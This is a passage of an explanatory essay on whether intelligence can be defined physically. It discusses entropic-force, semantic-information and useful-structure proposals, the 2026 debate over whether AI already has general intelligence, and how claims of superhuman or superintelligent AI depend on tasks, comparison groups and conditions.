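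Ball's defence is reasonable for a thought experiment, but a physical definition of intelligence needs more. Rubber bands pull back whether or not anyone calculates their entropy, but the causal entropic force acts only in a simulation whose programmer has added it, or in a machine that predicts its own possible futures and acts on the result. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that real agents might do this by sampling futures from a learned model of the world. In that case, "keep your options open" is a goal that evolution or an engineer has built into the agent, although we can write it in the notation of thermodynamics.

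There is also a technical problem. In *Comment*, a short reply to the paper, Kappen (2013) argues that the force in the paper's two simplest examples should be zero. In the corridor, the force arises because a step from an end square is less random than a step from the middle. But in the published model, the random kicks are equally strong everywhere and the walls reflect the particle elastically. Each reflected path mirrors the path the particle would have taken without the wall, so the wall doesn't reduce the variety of paths. If time advances in small steps, every step adds the same entropy wherever the particle starts, so the slope of the entropy is zero.

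If time is continuous, the path entropy becomes infinite. Kappen says comparing the motion with a reference motion could fix this, but the paper does not specify one. He allows that the objection might not apply to the tool and cooperation puzzles if the calculation omits some of the moving parts. For the particle and the pole, his argument implies that something missing from the published description produced the simulated behaviour.

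Another difficulty is that the force pushes a system towards the places where the random kicks are strongest, because by Kappen's formula stronger kicks increase the entropy of each step. A boat would head for a storm instead of a harbour, because the storm could carry it almost anywhere. Most people would say that the boat has fewer options in the storm, because the captain can't choose where it ends up. Empowerment avoids this problem by counting only the futures that a system's own actions can bring about.

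### When success means closing options

Even without the practical problems, scoring systems by how well they keep their futures open would rank success below failure on many tasks, because success at them means having fewer possible futures. Checkmate, for example, ends a game of chess. If a robot in the corridor has to hold down a button on the end wall, the force pushes it back to the middle. If a cart has to lay its pole flat for storage, the force swings the pole up instead.

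A defender of the entropic measure could reply that closing some options now may open more later. A robot that spends an hour at its charger can then move for a day, so a long enough horizon would favour charging. This is a good answer when the task is a means to something else, as charging is. But a long horizon also includes consequences unrelated to the task. A basketball player who has taken a gambler's money may have more options after throwing the game than after winning it, in which case the measure would favour throwing it, whatever the player wanted.

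The proposal therefore supplies a goal, but intelligent people often have other goals. Someone who marries, has a child or spends ten years on one mathematical problem gives up many possible futures, and we don't consider them less intelligent for it.

### Staying in existence

Living things have to survive before they can do anything else. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, use survival to decide which information matters to a system. Ordinary information theory measures correlations without asking whether they are of any use. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call a correlation between a system and its environment semantic information if the system needs it to stay in existence. They find out by experiment, usually an imaginary one:

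1. Choose the system, its environment, a period of time and the probabilities of the possible starting states.
2. Scramble the information by pairing systems with environments at random, so that what a system has stored no longer matches its surroundings.
3. Let the original and scrambled versions run for the chosen period, and compare how well the system survives in each.
4. Scramble only part of the information, and find the smallest amount that the system can keep without surviving any less well. This amount is its semantic information.

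A rock lasts just as long if we move it to another field, so its information about its original field has almost no value to it. The same is true of a hurricane over an hour, if we move it to another place with warm water and cool air. But a bird that has hidden food for the winter remembers where the food is. If we move the bird to another forest, those memories are useless and it may starve.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also simulate an agent that starts in the middle of a row of five locations and knows which one contains food. This knowledge amounts to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. The agent can eat food from one location away, so it only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in one of the three central locations. That takes 1.37 bits, so about 59 per cent of the agent's information is semantic. If the agent instead moves away from food, it does worse with the information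 than without it, so the information has negative value.

This approach handles the switch on the dam much better than a ratio of work to information does. The switch lasts equally long whether it opens the gates at the right time or the wrong time, so it has no semantic information, however much water it releases. The approach also shows why information can bring in far more energy than acquiring it uses. Suppose a hamburger containing a million joules is in one of two places, and a system has time to visit only one. The minimum work needed to find out which place is the same as the minimum for erasing a bit, a tiny fraction of a joule. Without that bit, the system misses the hamburger half the time and gets 500,000 joules less on average.

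### Who decides what counts as survival?

To compare survival, Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure how well a system still exists by its negative entropy, so lower entropy counts as better. A bacterium whose atoms could be in almost any arrangement is almost certainly dead, because the possible arrangements of an *E. coli* bacterium's atoms outnumber the living ones by a factor of roughly 2 to the power of 46 million.

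Low entropy is necessary for life but not sufficient, and a system can keep its entropy low without keeping its identity. Kolchinsky and Wolpert note that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a person who turned into a rhinoceros might have lost nothing by this measure. They discuss an alternative, the probability that the system stays within a set of viable states, but someone has to list those states. They say that the scientist chooses the measure of survival, and that the boundary, the period and the starting probabilities are also choices.

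In defence of these choices, they argue that a measure of survival, unlike a list of tasks, can apply to any physical system, and that a system with almost any other goal must keep existing to achieve it. They also suggest choosing the boundary, period and starting probabilities that give the most semantic information, which might pick out agents automatically. This is similar to Fagan's rule for choosing a boundary, but it is more likely to work because a switch alone would score zero.

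Survival is still the wrong goal for some intelligent behaviour. A worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal. Its information about the intruder helps save the hive but shortens its own life, so the information has negative value if the system is the bee and positive value if the system is the hive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe negative value as a sign that a system is taking the wrong actions. That description seems to fit an animal that swims away from food but not a firefighter who enters a burning building.

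AI systems raise a harder problem, because most of them do nothing to keep themselves in existence. If a chess program runs on a laptop for an hour and we scramble its information about the board by showing it positions from other people's games, its moves will make no sense, but the laptop will run just as well. So even a program that could beat the world champion has zero semantic information about the board.

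Over a year the result might change, because an owner might delete a program that plays nonsense. The program's information about the board would then help it survive, but only because the owner likes good chess. Two identical copies could have different amounts of semantic information because one owner is more patient. If we measure survival by entropy, deletion might not count as harm, because a disk known to contain only zeros has very low entropy.

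Kolchinsky and Wolpert could accept all this, because they set out to define meaningful information and agency, not intelligence. A chess program might lack the kind of agency that a bacterium has. But if we used their measure to define intelligence, the bacterium would count as more intelligent than the chess program.

### Three learners and one useful bit

Djordjevic keeps Kolchinsky and Wolpert's distinction between useful and useless information, but allows goals other than survival. He defines intelligence as the capacity of an adaptive system with limited resources to acquire, compress and use "useful internal structure", and reports it as three quantities instead of one score:

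- Adaptive reach is the system's average probability of success over a chosen range of environments.
- Useful structure is the number of bits that its internal state carries about the features of the world that matter for success, beyond what its past observations already contain.
- Acquisition efficiency is the gain in useful structure divided by the energy dissipated in learning.

To compare systems at different temperatures, Djordjevic multiplies the efficiency by Landauer's minimum energy, kT ln 2. The result has no unit and equals the number of useful bits gained per erasure if every erasure uses only that minimum.

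His example has two random bits, a signal and a distraction. In each of eight training episodes, a learner sees both bits and chooses an action, which succeeds if it matches the signal. One learner stores only the signal, another stores every combination of the two bits in a lookup table, and the third stores only the distraction.

| Learner | Bits stored | Useful bits | Erasures | Useful bits per erasure | Adaptive reach | Training accuracy |
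|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule learner | 1 | 1 | 16 | 0.0625 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Lookup table | 2 | 1 | 24 | 0.0417 | 0.54 | 100% |
| Noise memoriser | 1 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Training accuracy can't distinguish the rule learner from the lookup table. Ranking them by bits stored would put the lookup table first, although half of what it stores is useless. Adaptive reach does distinguish them. Djordjevic estimated it over 1,000 environments with one to four distracting bits, and the table often failed when the distractions changed. The energy figures are less informative because he assumed the number of erasures per episode (two for a one-bit memory and three for the table) instead of measuring energy use.

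Changing the goal reverses which learner is more efficient. If the action has to match the distraction instead of the signal, the noise memoriser has one useful bit and the rule learner has none. The noise memoriser's efficiency rises from 0 to 0.0625 and the rule learner's falls from 0.0625 to 0, although neither learner has changed.

The result is different if the goal is reversed, so that an action succeeds only when it doesn't match the signal. The rule learner's memory still contains one useful bit, because knowing which action matches the signal also shows which action doesn't. But if the learner keeps choosing actions as before, it fails every time, and its adaptive reach falls from 1 to 0. Useful structure is therefore less sensitive to the goal than success is, because it depends on which facts matter but not on which outcome someone prefers.

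Djordjevic says that the criterion of success is "a parameter of the framework, not something derived from physics alone". For an organism it might be survival, and for an AI system it might be a goal or a safety constraint that people specify. He regards this as unavoidable, and notes that behavioural definitions also rely on someone's choice of tasks or rewards. He also proposes a test that applies once the goal is fixed. Useful structure should be a better predictor of how well a system adapts to new conditions than its size, energy use or total stored information. If it isn't, the case for the framework is weaker.

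Perhaps we could avoid choosing a goal by working out which one a system already has. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, tried this with a triangle that moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. They compared two explanations of its path: a "device" reacts to whatever is in front of it, while an "agent" heads for a balloon, with occasional mistakes. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable if it was an agent. When it ran in circles or followed the walls, the device explanation was far better. But Orseau and colleagues had listed the four possible goals in advance, and following walls was not one of them. They conclude that the answer depends partly on the observer's background knowledge. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, start from physics and propose a mathematical way to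 determine which computations the universe is executing. Kosoy would then look for a simple goal that a given program pursues well, but simplicity depends on the choice of language, as it does in Legg and Hutter's definition. Some such preference is necessary because behaviour alone cannot determine a goal. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, cite a standard result that a goal which gives every outcome a reward of zero is consistent with any behaviour.

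### Velocity and free energy are relative too

Even if someone always has to choose the goal, intelligence could still be a physical quantity, because many physical quantities depend on a choice. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30, her velocity is 1 metre per second relative to the carriage and 31 relative to the track, and both figures are objectively correct.

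Free energy, the energy available to do work, is an even closer comparison. Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out that the work we can extract from a system depends on how far it is from equilibrium with a heat bath at a given temperature. For example, if a stone at 400 K needs 1,000 joules to warm by one degree, a perfect engine could get about 13,700 joules of work from it as it cools in surroundings at 300 K. The engine could get about 61,400 joules from the same stone in surroundings at 200 K, and none in surroundings at 400 K.

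Abel and colleagues make a similar argument about agency, the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. They argue that whether a thermostat is an agent depends on our reference frame, meaning where we draw its boundary, which variables we use to describe causes, and what we count as pursuing a goal and as adapting. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of a perspective instead of a system. But velocity also depends on a reference frame, and it is still objective once we choose one. Similarly, anyone can check that Djordjevic's rule learner stores one bit about the signal and none about the distraction.

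The comparison with velocity and free energy is not exact. We need only a velocity to specify the reference frame and a temperature to specify the surroundings, and physics tells us how to convert from one choice to another. We subtract 30 to get from the track to the carriage, and we can calculate the stone's free energy in any surroundings from the stone's temperature and heat capacity. No such rule exists for goals. The rule learner and the lookup table each have one useful bit when success depends on the signal. When success depends on the distraction, the table still has one but the rule learner has none, and nobody could have predicted this from their first scores. We would have to examine each system again for every new goal, and the number of possible goals is unlimited.

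An engineer calculating free energy also seldom has to choose the temperature, because the surrounding air or water determines it, but a basketball team's surroundings don't determine whether it should try to win. Once someone has chosen that goal, we could in principle measure how many bits of information relevant to the result a player has, and how many joules of energy it took to learn them.

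## Does intelligence need a physical definition at all?

The physical measures of intelligence proposed so far all depend on someone's choice of a goal, a system boundary or a set of tasks. How much this matters depends on whether we need a physical definition to call something intelligent. In February 2026, four researchers argued that AI already has general intelligence without using a physical definition. Their critics wanted a stricter definition. Other researchers think we can manage without one for now, or that we should stop using the word "intelligence".

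### Clear cases without exact boundaries

In a 2026 Nature comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks answer yes. They start from a common informal definition, that a system has general intelligence if it can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". This requires abilities in several areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning (breadth), and strong performance in each (depth).

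They do not say exactly how much breadth and depth is enough. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes their view that any exact threshold is "inevitably arbitrary" but that we can recognise clear cases without one. For example, people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not, even though it calculates better than anyone. Many ordinary words work this way. We can tell a child from an adult without knowing exactly when childhood ends.

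Erika Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the University of California, describes the three levels of evidence that it uses:

- The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a test in March 2025, judges who chatted by text with GPT-4.5 took it for a human 73 per cent of the time.
- The expert level requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
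- The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make.

Chen and colleagues judged that the leading language models had reached the first two levels, and argued that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. We judge whether other people understand by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues want us to judge machines the same way.

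But a language model falls between the clear cases. It can discuss law and write a poem, like a person, but it usually waits for someone to give it a task, like a calculator. Chen and colleagues reply that intelligence does not require autonomy, because an oracle that only answered questions could still be intelligent. They also deny that it requires an able body, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking. These arguments may be good, but they concern which similarities to people matter, and the clear cases can't settle that. In a comment on the Daily Nous report, Daniel Story points out that the definition takes its list of tasks from humans, yet when critics object that some of those tasks need a body, Chen and colleagues call the objection anthropocentric.

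### Does a definition have to state an essence?

The philosopher Edward Feser replied in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (Catholic World Report, 2026) that we can't find out whether AI is intelligent until we know what intelligence is. He thinks the definition in Nature breaks three rules of logic. It is circular if "cognitive" tasks just means tasks that require intelligence. It is too broad because it doesn't distinguish intelligence from a good imitation. It also lists things that intelligence makes possible, such as mathematics and science, instead of stating its essence, meaning what makes it intelligence. Similarly, water is clear because of its chemical composition, but being clear isn't what makes it water.

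Feser explains the second fault with the example of a gold miner. If the miner defines gold as anything yellow and metallic, he can "prove" that pyrite, or fool's gold, is gold. Even if he has found real gold, this definition can't show it. In the same way, Feser argues, a definition that an imitation could satisfy can't show that a machine is intelligent.

Gold does have a definition of the kind Feser wants, since every gold atom has 79 protons. But people could tell gold from pyrite for thousands of years before anyone knew about protons. Gold flattens under a hammer while pyrite shatters, and gold weighs almost four times as much as the same volume of pyrite. The miner's mistake was to rely on colour alone. He needed a test that pyrite would fail, and he could have used either of these without knowing gold's essence.

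The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting at Daily Nous, describes a giant look-up table that stores a suitable reply to everything a person might type. It would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. No such table could exist, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ strings of 100 words, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin answers that the size doesn't matter, because the example shows that good output does not logically guarantee intelligence. He is right about the logic, but since the table is impossible, any real machine that converses well must work in some more compact way, and we can ask how. Choi's intelligence density, for instance, distinguishes a multiplication program from a table of products without saying what intelligence essentially is.

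Better tests of behaviour can also reveal differences that a simple test misses. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The models' ratings often matched people's, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue from this that similar outputs can come from very different processes. However, the difference did show up in the models' behaviour once the experimenters looked at confidence as well as ratings.

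Feser thinks no test is necessary, because we already know how computers work. He compares them to stage magicians. However good the trick, we know it isn't real magic, because sleight of hand can't produce magic. He argues that computers respond only to the physical properties of symbols, not to their meaning, so they can only simulate intelligence.

But a neuron also responds to electrical and chemical signals, not to what they mean. If this argument showed that computers can't think, it would seem to show that brains can't either. Feser can avoid that conclusion because he believes human thought is not wholly physical. He defines intelligence as the connected abilities to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another. So a definition can state an essence without being physical, and if Feser is right about human thought, a physical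 definition of intelligence is impossible.

### Fire before chemistry

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do not think we need to wait for a definition. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that people made fire long before they understood combustion, and that a forest fire burns people whether or not they know any chemistry. They treat "intelligence" as a label for something we observe but don't yet understand well. For example, humans won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry in thirty years and chimpanzees won none, and that difference is real and has to do with brains, whatever the explanation turns out to be.

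Yudkowsky and Soares apply the label to capabilities, particularly predicting and steering the world, not to the processes that produce them. They allow that an AI system doing world-class research thousands of times faster than the best scientists might not be "truly intelligent" on some definitions, but say its effects would be just as large. This is a good reply to Feser if our concern is what AI will do, because a program that only imitates a chess player still wins the game, whereas a jeweller can't hammer pyrite into a ring.

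The comparison with fire works less well if we ask whether the label refers to a single phenomenon. Before modern chemistry, it was reasonable to think that the sun was a great fire, because it gives off heat and light. Chemists later found that fire is a rapid reaction between a fuel and oxygen, and physicists found that the sun runs on nuclear fusion. Applying knowledge of bonfires to the sun would have given badly wrong answers. For example, burning coal releases about 3 × 10⁷ joules per kilogram, so a coal sun with the real sun's mass (2 × 10³⁰ kilograms) and power (3.8 × 10²⁶ watts) would burn out in about 5,000 years. But the reaction of food with oxygen in our cells, which has no flame, turned out to be closely related to fire.

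People were right to call their cooking fires "fire", and went wrong only when they applied the word to something that looked similar. The word "intelligence" carries the same risk. Humans build particle accelerators, write novels and plan military campaigns, so it is natural to think that one thing lies behind all these achievements. But a chess program can beat every human player and do none of these things. So when a machine matches people in one area, we can't assume that it has the other abilities that usually accompany that skill in people.

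*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) notes that humans are the only available example of general intelligence, so we can't easily tell which of our features any such system would need and which just happen to be ours. The paper counts a feature as a requirement only if a system without it would fail across some substantial class of tasks. It also argues that human intelligence depends on institutions and on passing knowledge between generations. This complicates the example of the Nobel Prizes, because people with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years without any chemistry. Brains still matter, since a chimpanzee with access to the same libraries and universities would not win a prize, but the prizes measure the combined effect of all three.

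### Hungry octopuses and money

Chen and colleagues call intelligence "a functional property that can be realized in different substrates". A functional property groups things by what they do. Bees, swallows and airliners all fly, and physics explains how each stays in the air, but they are made of different materials and work in different ways. Philosophers call such a property multiply realisable. If intelligence is multiply realisable, there may be no physical property that all intelligent systems share, even though each of them is physical.

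The best-known argument of this kind comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who was attacking the theory that mental states are physical and chemical states of the brain. In *The nature of mental states*, reprinted in 1975, Putnam argues roughly as follows:

1. If hunger is a certain physical state of the brain, every hungry animal must be in that state.
2. Octopuses get hungry and so do mammals, but their brains evolved separately.
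3. It is therefore very unlikely that the same physical state accounts for hunger in both.
4. The theory is supposed to cover every mental state, so a single exception is enough to refute it.

The argument is about probability. Putnam admits that a shared state is possible, since octopuses and mammals separately evolved eyes with very similar structures.

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extends the argument to other sciences with the example of money. Gresham's law in economics holds that bad money drives out good. If gold coins and cheap metal coins have the same face value, people spend the cheap ones and keep the gold. Every payment is a physical event, but people can pay with strings of shell beads, banknotes or signed cheques. A physical description covering all payments would be a long list of unrelated alternatives, and it would not appear in any law of physics. Fodor concludes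 that we can believe everything is physical without believing that every useful concept corresponds to a physical one. He adds that this is an empirical question, although a physical property common to all payments would be "an accident on a cosmic scale".

A standard objection is that temperature is multiply realisable too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* explains that temperature in a gas is the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but in a solid it is slightly different because the molecules can only vibrate in place. Even a vacuum can have a temperature if it contains radiation. Yet Thomson defined temperature physically, as a ratio of heats, without mentioning molecules. Having many realisations therefore rules out a definition in terms of one material or mechanism, but not a more abstract physical definition. The philosopher Paul Churchland once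 suggested looking to the thermodynamics of systems far from equilibrium for what cognitive systems have in common, which is close to the approach Fagan and others have taken.

Another philosopher, Lawrence Shapiro, doubts that multiply realisable concepts are useful. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one don't count as different ways of pulling a cork, because the metal doesn't affect how they do it. If two devices do work in very different ways, Shapiro thinks there will be little to say about both, apart from "numbingly dull" truths such as that all mousetraps can catch mice. The same argument can be applied to intelligence. If brains and language models work alike in the ways that matter, we should look for what they share, but if they don't, there may be few interesting laws about intelligence in general.

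Evidence from brains is mixed on whether different physical structures can do the same job. In *Multiple Realizability*, a short encyclopedia article, Polger (2024) notes that people rely on the hippocampus for memory, while bees rely on quite different structures called mushroom bodies. He also describes experiments in which researchers redirected ferrets' optic nerves to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The ferrets could see, which seemed to show that a different kind of brain tissue can do the same job. Sceptics replied that these ferrets saw much less well than normal ones, and that the hearing area had developed some of the structure of a normal visual area.

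Even if intelligence has no physical definition, physics can still explain what each intelligent system does. In *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, Sober (1999) compares this to smoking. Different cigarettes might contain different carcinogens, but the chemistry of each would explain why its smokers get cancer.

Intelligence as a functional concept is also more demanding than the Nature comment suggests. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the comment's conclusion to functionalism, the theory that something is a mental state because of the role it plays. But Putnam's functionalism concerns a system's internal organisation, which is how its states lead to one another and to behaviour. Maudlin's look-up table could match a person's replies and still have the wrong organisation. For Putnam, similar behaviour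 is a reason to suspect similar organisation, but not proof of it.

### How biologists manage with fitness

Biological fitness is perhaps the closest parallel to intelligence as a functional concept. Rosenberg (1978), in *The Supervenience of Biological Concepts*, argues that fitness supervenes on an organism's physical, behavioural and ecological properties, meaning that two organisms can't differ in fitness unless they also differ in one of those properties. But a fast cheetah and a well-camouflaged moth needn't share any physical property that makes them fit.

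If we define fitness as the number of offspring an organism has, "the fittest leave the most offspring" is true by definition and explains nothing. Likewise, if we define intelligence as success, saying that someone succeeded because they were intelligent explains nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, most philosophers of biology avoid this problem by treating fitness as a tendency to leave offspring, much as fragility is a tendency to break. A glass can be fragile and never break, and a fit animal can be unlucky and die young. If we treat intelligence as a tendency to solve problems, a test score is evidence of intelligence rather than intelligence itself, so the test can be wrong.

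Turning this tendency into a formula is surprisingly hard. Suppose each generation lives for a year. One organism and all its descendants have two offspring each, while another and all its descendants have one each in odd years and three each in even years. Both average two, but in the fourth generation the first has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 descendants and the second has only 1 × 3 × 1 × 3 = 9. A definition therefore has to include variation as well as the average, and biologists have found other factors that matter in some circumstances. Philosophers have proposed formulas based on the very long run, but in practice biologists use many measures of fitness.

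Biology has done well without a physical definition of fitness, so research on intelligence might too. But all measures of fitness concern descendants, so biologists agree on what counts as success even when they disagree about how to calculate it. Intelligence has no such shared standard, so someone has to choose what counts as success.

### Should we stop using the word?

Pinker thinks that "general intelligence", as people use it in discussions of AI, is meaningless. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters…*, on his website, he makes an exception for the g of intelligence testing, which he compares to horsepower, a meaningful variable that doesn't explain how a car moves. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) also questions whether intelligence is a real, fixed property underlying good performance, and proposes evaluating models by how broad a range of tasks they do well.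 Chen and colleagues mention the view that general intelligence doesn't exist even in humans. They call it coherent but set it aside as "too disconnected from most AI discourse".

One reason to drop the word "intelligence" is that people often agree about what a system can do but disagree about whether to call it intelligent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a 2023 paper that reported "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in an early frontier model. Critics largely accepted the paper's description of what the model did, but not that it amounted to general intelligence. The standard for intelligence also changes. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) describes how people used chess as a stand-in for thinking until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, after which chess mattered much less. The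 cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that we change the standard to keep real intelligence for ourselves. Saying only that a program beats every human at chess avoids these problems, because the claim doesn't depend on how we define intelligence.

But asking whether a system can reason or plan raises the same questions about imitation as asking whether it is intelligent, and physicists have no definition of reasoning either. To avoid those questions, we would have to describe narrow tasks, such as proving a theorem or translating a page, and the list would soon become unmanageable. We would also lose a useful summary. Scores on different tests tend to rise together, among people and among AI models, so we can use a general word to predict something about performance on tasks nobody has tested yet. The word can be useful without referring to a single mechanism, just as "athletic"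 is a useful description of people even though sprinting and weightlifting depend on different muscles.

### What can we say about an AI system?

Suppose an AI system passes university exams in twenty subjects and writes good software, but nobody understands in detail how it works. What we can claim about it depends on which view we take:

| View of intelligence | What we can claim now | What we would need to claim more |
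|---|---|---|
| A definition must state its essence | The system gives good answers, but may only be imitating intelligence | An agreed account of the essence, and evidence that the system has it |
| It is a label for an observed phenomenon | The system has some of the abilities that make people powerful | Tests of the other abilities, because they may not come together in machines |
| It is a functional concept | The system is probably intelligent if its behaviour is good evidence of the right organisation | A description of that organisation, and a look inside the system |
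| The word should go | The system passes these exams and writes this software | More tests, each of which supports only a claim about that ability |

None of these views requires a physical definition. Feser's account of intelligence isn't physical, Yudkowsky and Soares judge by capabilities, and someone who gives up the word "intelligence" has nothing to define. A functionalist could welcome a physical definition but doesn't need one to recognise intelligent systems. A physical definition would be most useful for comparing amounts of intelligence in very different systems, which is what Fagan and Chattopadhyay want to do.

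### Missing, impossible or meaningless?

Saying that no physical definition of intelligence exists yet is different from saying that none is possible, or that the concept is meaningless. It is easy to move from one claim to the next, but each needs different evidence.

The problems with the current proposals are good evidence that no satisfactory definition exists yet, but weak evidence about whether one will be found. Temperature, for example, had no definition in 1840 that didn't depend on a particular substance, but it had one by 1854.

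An argument that no physical definition of intelligence is possible must also cover proposals nobody has made yet. Multiple realisability does not rule out a physical definition, since temperature is multiply realisable and has one. The dependence of intelligence on goals is a stronger objection. It rules out a definition like that of mass, which refers to no goal, but leaves open a physical definition that takes a goal as an input.

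Intelligence could be a meaningful concept even if it had no physical definition. Nobody can define money in terms of physics, but we can check whether someone has paid the rent. The word "intelligence" causes trouble because people use several definitions at once, and these can give different answers about the same system. OpenAI's charter, as Scientific American reports, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In their Nature comment, Chen and colleagues accept that the language models they discuss typically act only when a user gives them a task. Those models could therefore have general intelligence by the comment's definition but lack the autonomy that OpenAI's definition of AGI requires. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises the comment for slipping from one term to the other, and Quattrociocchi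 and colleagues accuse it of redefining AGI.

The choice of definition can also have legal consequences. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts must verify any claim by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. The panel's decision affects Microsoft's rights to the technology. If the panel uses the definition in OpenAI's charter, it won't have to decide what intelligence is, but it will have to decide what counts as economically valuable work and how much of it is "most".

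## What kind of comparison does "superhuman" make?

OpenAI's definition of AGI compares AI systems with people, and so does the word "superhuman". A pocket calculator is superhuman at multiplication. Nobody disputes this, because everyone knows what a calculator does and assumes the comparison is with people who don't have one.

Most AI systems do many different things, so we need more detail. Suppose a company calls its translation program superhuman. We can't check the claim until the company states four things:

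1. The tasks. The program may translate news reports well and poems badly.
2. The people. It may beat most bilingual adults but lose to professional translators.
3. The conditions, such as time, tools and cost. A translator with a dictionary and a whole day may beat the program, but not if both have ten minutes.
4. The way of combining scores. If the program makes fewer mistakes but the translator writes better prose, someone has to decide how much each counts.

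"Superhuman" then means better than those people at those tasks under those conditions.

The conditions of a comparison are easy to overlook. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose giving people and AI systems the same instructions, answer format and access to tools. But they would also test an AI system together with its built-in tools, because the two are often hard to separate. They admit that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. They would measure speed separately from ability, because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections.

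### Good, Bostrom and superintelligence

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. This argument needs only that one activity, so it would apply equally to a machine that surpassed everyone at designing machines but was very bad at writing history.

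The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence is now better known. As quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026), it describes a mind that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually all" allows some exceptions, and someone has to decide which domains are of interest. Bostrom also uses more than one comparison group. In his account of how AI might progress, a machine first matches an ordinary human, then all of humanity combined, and finally becomes a "strong superintelligence" that vastly exceeds humanity's combined abilities. A machine could be far more capable than an ordinary human and still fall far short of humanity combined.

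*From AGI to ASI* gives more of the missing details. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts may use only the technology of 2010. Without this kind of limit, they could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem for them, so no machine could beat them. This definition is unusually complete, but nobody can assemble such a group for every task, so testers would have to guess how well the group would do.

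*From AGI to ASI* also considers a system that performs as well as human experts in many fields, such as law and chemistry, but no better. No single person could match it in all those fields, so it would arguably be a kind of superintelligence too. Whether we call it superhuman depends on whether we compare it with a different expert in each field or with one person across all of them.

### Levels of AGI

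Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, define "superhuman" as the top of a scale. They rate each system by how well it performs, and separately by whether it is narrow (able to do a limited set of tasks) or general. Above level 0, which means no AI, the levels are:

| Level | Performance required | Examples of narrow systems |
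|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100 per cent of people | AlphaFold, Stockfish |

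A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90 per cent of the comparison group. Level 4 was called "Virtuoso" in the original version. A general system at level 5 would be an artificial superintelligence and would have to outperform everyone at a wide range of tasks.

The comparison group contains only people who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, for instance, testers would leave out adults who can't read or aren't fluent. But Morris and colleagues don't always seem to follow this rule. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. Most people aren't skilled at drawing, so a comparison with trained illustrators could have put DALL-E 2 at a lower level.

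Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks a general system must do, or what share of them. They also don't explain how to establish the human benchmarks, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* points out. They leave open whether the people used for comparison should have tools, but suggest that it may depend on the task. For example, it makes sense to judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative.

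### Why a percentile can't show how far ahead a system is

A percentile is a rank, so it doesn't measure how far one performer is ahead of another. If the fastest of 1,000 typists types 150 words a minute, a program that produces 151 words a minute beats 100 per cent of them, and so does one that produces 15,000.

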